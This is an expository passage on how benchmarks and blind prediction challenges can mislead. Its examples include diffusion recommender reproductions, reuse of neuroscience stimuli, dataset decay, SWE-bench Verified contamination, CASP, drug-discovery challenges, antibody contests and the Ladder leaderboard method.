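The newest evidence concerns recommenders built on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data and are best known for generating images. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) tried to reproduce nine of these recommenders from 2023 and 2024. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4DiRec*, only a minority of the original results were fully reproducible, and well-tuned simpler methods often scored higher than the published diffusion results.

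Most of this work tests old claims on the data that produced them. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 50 papers from a conference track devoted to reproducibility. The papers relied heavily on the same few sources, especially MovieLens, Amazon and LastFM, and 29 did not say how they split the data. Of the 17 that reproduced a single earlier paper, nine added no new dataset. Such studies can show that an old baseline was too weak, but not whether the stronger baseline would also win on different data.

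Weak baselines are common in other fields too. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 survey papers by Liao, Taori and colleagues, describes simple methods that matched or beat complex ones in areas including robot control, 3D reconstruction and clinical prediction. The researchers treat weak baselines as a separate problem from overfitting through test-set reuse, for which they found little evidence. An older method also remained competitive with newer ones on the original Tox21 test.

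### Neuroscience: 92 pictures

Neuroscientists often reuse data to learn about the brain rather than to rank methods. Many have studied how people recognise objects with the same 92 pictures of animals, people, places and things. An influential 2008 paper used the pictures to compare human brain scans with recordings from monkeys. In 2014, another team showed them to new volunteers. It used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, to record where the brain responded, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields, to record when. The team later made these recordings public.

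Grootswagers and Robinson (2021), in *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data*, counted more than 35 publications that used these pictures or recordings. They searched citation lists by hand, so they probably missed some.

The pictures have several faults. The "human body" category includes a picture of hair, and a wolf figurine counts as animate. More seriously, many of the animate pictures show faces, which look more alike than the inanimate objects do. Studies with these pictures often find a sharp difference between the brain's responses to living and non-living things, but part of that difference may come from the pictures' shapes. The difference is smaller in studies that control for visual similarity.

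Scanning new people would not solve this problem, because they would see the same faces and respond to the same shapes. The finding could replicate every time and still be wrong about living things in general. A better test would use new pictures, matched so that living and non-living things look equally alike. When researchers reuse the recordings, a result may also depend on chance features of those particular volunteers or scans, and testing for this requires new recordings.

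Grootswagers and Robinson identify a risk, but they did not reanalyse the studies or measure how many findings are wrong, and they say they do not mean to refute any of the studies. They argue that researchers relied on this dataset partly because few similar ones were available. They do not blame open data, and they recommend collecting more datasets using larger picture collections such as THINGS, which has more than 26,000 images.

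### Dataset decay

Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) show in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* that when many researchers test hypotheses on the same open dataset, one after another, the number of false positives grows.

Suppose 20 teams each run one independent test on a dataset, at the usual 5% level, and none of the effects they are looking for exists. The expected number of false positives is

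$$20\times 0.05=1,$$

and the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

With 100 such tests, we would expect five false positives and would almost certainly get at least one. If journals publish mainly positive results, readers may see the false positives but not the many negative results.

Twenty tests on 20 separate datasets would also produce one false positive on average. But a single team running all 20 tests on one dataset would normally correct for the number of tests. It could require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which would reduce the chance of any false positive to about 5%. Twenty separate teams usually make no such correction, because each sees only its own test.

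Real tests on shared data are also rarely independent. If the volunteers happen to be unusual, several related hypotheses may appear to be true at once, and later papers will seem to confirm earlier ones. The average number of false positives stays the same, but they tend to occur together. New data would help, since a false positive has only a 5% chance of passing a second, independent test at the 5% significance level.

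Thompson and colleagues discuss ways to correct for tests by earlier teams, but these corrections are hard to apply. Under the simple correction above, the twentieth team would need much stronger evidence than the first, just because it started later. Someone would also have to count every test, including unpublished ones.

### Coding: when the tests reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. An AI system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then changes the code to fix it. Automated tests determine whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after programmers had checked the tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

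In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Some of the problems had leaked into models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These scoring errors would remain even if no model had seen the tasks.

The two faults can reinforce each other. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks have tests that accept only the project's original fix, perhaps because they require a function name that the task description does not mention. Model A had none of the tasks in its training data and correctly solves 90, including nine of those ten. The tests reject all nine, so A scores 81. Model B solves only 72 of the other 90 tasks but has memorized the original fixes for the faulty ten, so it scores 82 and ranks above A, even though A solved more tasks correctly.

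Replacing the ten faulty tests would correct this ranking, since A would then score 90 and B would still score 82. But B would keep its advantage from memorized solutions. Removing that advantage would require new tasks whose solutions were not in B's training data.

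## Blind prediction challenges: test data that no entrant has seen

In a blind prediction challenge, the organisers obtain experimental results that are not yet public, entrants submit predictions, and the organisers compare the predictions with the results. The 2014 Tox21 challenge worked this way. Entrants cannot tune a method to results they have no access to, but the test set can still be too small to rank them reliably, and its cases can still resemble the training data.

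### CASP: predicting structures before publication

The best-known blind challenge in biology is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and entrants try to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Each round has four steps:

1. Laboratories that have just solved a protein's structure, or soon will, agree to keep it secret for a while.
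2. The organisers give entrants the protein's sequence.
3. Entrants submit their predicted structures before a deadline.
4. Independent assessors, who have not entered, compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

According to Schwartz and colleagues, the search-engine contests at TREC used a similar design first, but CASP made it prominent in computational biology. They credit CASP with identifying two major advances, Rosetta and AlphaFold2. Rosetta combined statistical and physical methods and was far ahead of its competitors at predicting protein shapes from scratch. AlphaFold2, a deep-learning system from Google DeepMind, replaced methods like Rosetta.

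A fixed public test set could not have shown either advance as convincingly. AlphaFold2 learned from large public archives of known structures, which could have included any public test protein or a close relative. Rosetta's developers could have adjusted their program, even unintentionally, until it reproduced shapes they already knew. A test set drawn from the public archive would also have been too easy. Schwartz and colleagues report that before 2000, when a US programme began to favour unfamiliar proteins, more than 70% of newly solved structures had at least 95% sequence similarity to an older one. A program could do well on such proteins by copying the older structure. Unpublished structures can also resemble published ones, so CASP's assessors still have to consider how closely each protein resembles known ones.

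A CASP result shows that a method worked, but not why. AlphaFold2 combined a new design with a great deal of computing power and decades of data, and its score doesn't show how much each contributed. It still performed poorly on proteins that switch between shapes.

The choice of metric also affects the results of a blind test. Suppose a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, and a program predicts both halves perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong. When the assessors lay the prediction over the real structure, many atoms will be far from their correct positions. Schwartz and colleagues warn that average distance, the usual measure, may be useless in such a case. The experimental structure is also an imperfect reference, because crystallizing a protein can change its shape.

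### The antiviral challenge

Drug discovery now has challenges of the same kind. In early 2025, the ASAP Discovery consortium, which develops antiviral drugs with public funding, ran one with OpenADMET and the benchmarking platform Polaris. The consortium was designing drugs for COVID-19 and MERS that would block the viruses' main protease, an enzyme that coronaviruses need to reproduce. It was approaching a patent disclosure and used a batch of unpublished measurements as the test data.

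Polaris' *antiviral potency 2025* sets out the rules. Entrants trained on the project's earlier molecules and predicted results for later ones, as a chemist in the project would have had to do. In the challenge's three parts, they predicted each molecule's position in the enzyme, its potency (how little of it blocks the enzyme), and five ADMET properties. They could submit as often as they liked, but the organisers scored only the last submission. The table gives some scores from Polaris' *Antiviral Drug Discovery 2025*.

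| Part | Measure | First | Second | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the enzyme | share within 2 ångströms of the true position | 86.4% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Potency | average error, lower is better | 0.509 | 0.516 | 0.522 |
| ADMET | average error, lower is better | 0.224 | 0.243 | 0.277 |

Potency is on a logarithmic scale, so an average error of 0.509 corresponds to a factor of about 3.2 in concentration. The top five entrants scored almost the same. Polaris' statistical test separated the winner from the rest, but the lead over second place was only 0.007, and Polaris acknowledges that its method probably underestimates the variation. The runner-up also ranked the molecules by potency better than the winner did. The ADMET winner had a clearer lead, but there too the runner-up ranked the molecules better.

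*ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* (2025) describes the ADMET runner-up, a graph network trained on public data covering more than 55 tasks. It finished second of 39, behind a model that used proprietary data, so the ranking doesn't show whether the winner had a better method or just better data. Health Tech World's *Global AI challenge tests Covid drug discovery* reports that the best approaches included pre-training on large chemical datasets, learning several tasks together and combining models. Solubility and clearance (how fast the body removes a drug) remained difficult to predict.

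Blind data can also contain leakage. Polaris' *Unblinded Dataset for the Potency challenge* explains that some molecules in the test data were mirror images of molecules in the training data. The two forms affect the enzyme differently, but entrants received identical text descriptions of them, so the same input had two different answers. The organisers therefore excluded five molecules from the scoring.

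In *A Computational Community Blind Challenge on Pan-Coronavirus Drug Discovery Data* (2026), MacDermott-Opeskin, Scheen and colleagues treat the challenge partly as a trial run, with lessons for the design of later OpenADMET challenges.

### The ExpansionRx challenge

The next challenge, which was much larger, used data from the company Expansion Therapeutics. It covered nine ADMET properties, again with earlier molecules for training and later ones for testing. OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* counts more than 370 participants and 4,000 submissions, or about 11 each. The data consisted of 25,000 measurements on more than 7,000 compounds, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026). Entrants saw their scores on part of the test data during the contest, and the final ranking used all of it.

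Collaborative Drug Discovery, a software company that hosted the data, also summarises reports from two of the leading teams. The second-placed team, from the drug company Merck, found that adding about 700,000 of the company's own compounds to its training data improved its predictions of solubility and of how strongly gut cells pump a drug back out. A model trained only on the challenge data did better for two other properties, including lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water). Merck's internal models explained about 90% of the variation in lipophilicity on the company's own later compounds, but only about 75% in the challenge. The team thinks differences in laboratory method were probably part of the reason.

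A test on Merck's own data could not have revealed that gap, even with a careful split by date. The other team, from EMD Serono, found that public data resembled the challenge compounds more closely than its internal data did. More data therefore helped only when the compounds and laboratory methods were similar enough. These possible explanations come from the teams' own accounts of a few models and were not tested across all the entrants.

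### Antibodies: good practice scores, weaker blind scores

In autumn 2025, Ginkgo Datapoints, part of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, ran a contest on antibodies, proteins used as many modern drugs. The 113 teams predicted five properties that affect whether a company can manufacture and deliver an antibody. They had public data on 246 antibodies that had reached clinical development, and the hidden test set had 80 others.

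The organisers supplied a five-fold split of the public data that kept antibodies whose sequences were at least 90% identical in the same fold. *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* (van Niekerk, Moller and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores as rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

| Property | Top score in cross-validation | Top score on the hidden antibodies |
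|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity (how strongly the surface repels water) | 0.758 | 0.708 |
| Self-association (sticking to copies of itself) | 0.653 | 0.356 |
| Yield from cells | 0.640 | 0.310 |
| Polyreactivity (sticking to unrelated molecules) | 0.559 | 0.337 |
| Thermostability | 0.140 | 0.392 |

The paper's abstract swaps the hidden-test scores for self-association and polyreactivity, but both fell sharply either way. Van Niekerk and colleagues attribute the falls to overfitting and to differences between the public and hidden antibodies. The contest results cannot separate these causes, because entrants had the answers to the public data and could tune their models to them, and the hidden antibodies came from a different source, a database of natural antibody sequences. The practice split, despite its precautions, did not reproduce that difference.

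Thermostability showed the opposite pattern. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest that the winning model suited the hidden antibodies better, but it could also have been luck. With 80 antibodies, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.11. By the same reasoning as for the drug-property leaderboards, the best of 100 independent models with no skill would score about 0.28 on average, so even in a blind test, a winning score of 0.310 is fairly weak evidence of skill.

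Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that the field needs larger datasets measured by standard methods. The small samples support this conclusion, though Ginkgo funded the study and has a commercial interest in producing such data.

### Limiting what entrants learn from their scores

If a contest shows entrants a score after each submission, the simplest protection against adaptive overfitting is to limit the number of submissions, as the DREAM challenges typically do. Under the square-root rule from the section on ImageNet, allowing a quarter as many submissions halves the worst-case overfitting. The antiviral potency challenge went further by scoring only the last submission. In the ExpansionRx challenge, the Merck team limited itself to fewer than 20 models, and its final scores for most properties were at least as good as its interim ones.

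The Ladder, the method that Blum and Hardt proposed, allows unlimited submissions but reveals less about each one. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Let *L<sub>t</sub>* be the error of submission *t* on the hidden cases, *R<sub>t</sub>* the error the entrant sees, and *η* the margin. Then

$$R_t=\begin{cases}L_t\text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of }\eta & \text{if } L_t<R_{t-1}-\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

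The first submission always receives a score. Here are five invented submissions with a margin of two percentage points.

| Submission | Actual error on hidden cases | Error needed for a new score | Error the entrant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | any | 24% |
| 2 | 26.3% | below 22% | 24% |
| 3 | 21.6% | below 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 20.5% | below 20% | 22% |
| 5 | 19.1% | below 20% | 20% |

Submission 2 was worse than submission 1, and submission 4 was better than submission 3, but the entrant sees only an unchanged score both times. An entrant therefore can't use small, possibly accidental differences to guide the next attempt. The coin-tossing strategy also fails, because the Ladder gives new scores only to the few sets of random answers that beat the record by the margin.

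With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's worst-case error grows no faster than about ((log *k*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.26.

The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. This version compares the new submission with the previous best case by case and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests the method would have done little harm to honest entrants.

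However, the guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 100 submissions and 1,000 cases, the Ladder's error bound is about 0.17, ignoring constant factors, which is far larger than the gaps between most methods. The guarantee also weakens if one person enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone used ten accounts, the organisers would need about ten times as many cases. For a biomedical contest with a few hundred cases, it is safer to keep a separate final test set and score entries on it only once.

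### Cost, narrowness and the end of secrecy

CASP and the antiviral challenge kept costs down by using experiments that laboratories were doing anyway. Challenges that test new predictions in the laboratory are much more expensive, and few organisers can afford to run one every year. In the CACHE challenges, entrants choose molecules that they expect to bind to a protein, and the organisers buy and test them. CACHE reports that 23 entrants selected 1,739 compounds for the third challenge, on a coronavirus protein. The challenge produced four new molecules that showed promise as starting points for drugs, according to Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #3 identifies four ‘hits’ for potential coronavirus treatment* (2024). A public dataset could not have provided this test, because nobody had measured most of the molecules that entrants might choose.

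Borrowed data are cheaper but narrow. *XIMP* (2026) lists the released antiviral data as 1,328 molecules for potency and 560 for stability in liver tests, including the training molecules. They all come from one project on two related enzymes. This keeps the laboratory methods consistent, which makes the scores easier to compare, but the best-scoring method may not do as well on a different family of molecules.

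While the answers are secret, outsiders also can't recompute the scores. Sculley and colleagues see a basic conflict for generative AI between reproducibility and keeping a test secure. They would treat a test as leaked once someone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. If they had to choose, they would give up reproducibility, and they want the field to repeat a trusted procedure with new tasks instead of rerunning a fixed benchmark. Drug-discovery challenges can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the answers once the contest ends. Polaris released both the answers and the scoring code for the antiviral challenge, so anyone can now check the scores. Rerunning the entrants' models is harder, because entrants could submit a written report instead of code. The euroSAMPL1 challenge, on predicting the acidity of molecules in water, addressed this by adding a peer evaluation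 of how reproducible the submissions were (NFDI4Chem's *euroSAMPL1 Blind Prediction Challenge Overview and Analysis Paper Published*).

Publishing the answers makes the results checkable, but it also turns the blind test into an ordinary benchmark. The ExpansionRx data became public in January 2026, and researchers were soon using them in different ways:

- *Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction* (2026) keeps the organisers' split by date.
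- *Mol-JEPA* (2026) reports results on the official splits where they exist, but adds three new ones that separate groups of similar molecules.
- *MolLedger* (2026) merges the data with three older sources and divides everything again with a scaffold split.

Each choice can be reasonable for its purpose, but the scores are not comparable, and only the first two can be compared with the contest results. Even then, the comparison favours the later model, because its developers could have looked at the answers. *Mol-JEPA* describes the ExpansionRx compounds as "entirely novel". They were new to the entrants in 2025, but the training data of a model trained after January 2026 may include them.

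### Pre-training makes independence harder to check

The developers of a traditional model choose its training data, so they can check whether the data include any test cases. Many newer models in biology are built on a foundation model, a large network that someone else has already trained on a broad collection of data such as protein sequences or gene activity. Its makers may keep the training data secret or update them regularly. A group that adapts the model to a new task can therefore be unsure whether the foundation model was trained on the test cases, even if the group split its own data correctly.

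Even without direct copies, training and test data may come from the same biological systems, laboratory procedures or experimental conditions, as Schwartz and colleagues point out. A model could then recognise patterns specific to a laboratory, much as the brain-tumour networks could pick up an image's source. Larger training collections make these shared origins more likely and harder to find.

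Researchers can at least compare the test cases with public sources. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on drug discovery, compares its held-out compounds for four proteins with structures from SureChEMBL, a database of chemicals in patents. A close match suggests that the compound may have been in a model's training data. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that it was not, since the training data may include papers or private data that the check did not cover.

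Measurements made after a model's training ended are safer, provided that the model cannot look anything up. The model cannot have memorized the answers, although its training data may still include close relatives of the test cases. Entrants may also start with different knowledge. In the antiviral challenge, the test was equally blind for everyone, but the ADMET winner had private data that the runner-up lacked. Schwartz and colleagues suggest separate tracks for models with public weights, for models available only through a company's servers, and for entrants with limited resources. This would make comparisons fairer, but a track for public weights would not by itself reveal differences in training data.

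### Maintaining benchmarks as infrastructure

Schwartz and colleagues still call the blind challenge the gold standard, but they think a single contest is not enough. They want the field to treat benchmarks as shared infrastructure maintained for years, rather than as datasets that come with a paper. In their "living benchmark", laboratories would keep producing new test data, and every release would carry a date so that researchers could tell which models might have trained on it. A public leaderboard for development would be separate from secret test sets, which the organisers would replace periodically. Funders would commit money for several years, and a neutral body such as the International Society for Computational Biology would oversee the system.

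Several of these proposals address failures that have already happened. Dated releases with clear rules for removing data would have helped users of the TDC leaderboards, who could not tell whether a dataset had changed. A maintained copy of Tox21 might have kept its original test set in use. New, secret test data are also the most direct way to guard against models having seen the test set while pre-training on public archives.

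Replacing the test data makes scores from different years hard to compare, and the proposals do not fully solve this problem. If a new model scores 0.80 on the 2028 test set and an old one scored 0.75 on the 2026 set, the field may have advanced or the new cases may be easier. To find out, the organisers would need to run the old model on the new cases, so entrants would have to hand over programs that still run years later. Many companies would refuse, and the failed reruns in earlier sections show how quickly research code stops working.

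They also suggest using the models to help choose the next experiments, by measuring the cases where the predictions are least certain. This would produce useful training data, but the scores would describe performance on unusually hard cases. A laboratory that wants to know how well a model works on typical molecules would still need a random or realistic sample.

Schwartz and colleagues propose that makers of models with secret training data certify what data they used and allow audits for leakage. A certificate would be reliable only if the maker's records were, and a search for exact copies would miss the related cases that Schwartz and colleagues warn about. An independent audit would be stronger, but companies have commercial reasons to resist one.

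Their paper makes recommendations but does not test a living benchmark or estimate what one would cost. CASP is the best evidence that such a benchmark can work, because it has set the same task with new proteins for three decades. OpenADMET comes close in drug discovery. After the ExpansionRx challenge, it ran one on PXR, a protein involved in harmful drug interactions, and generated a large dataset for it. But each of its challenges so far has covered different properties or molecules, so their winning scores cannot yet be compared to show progress.
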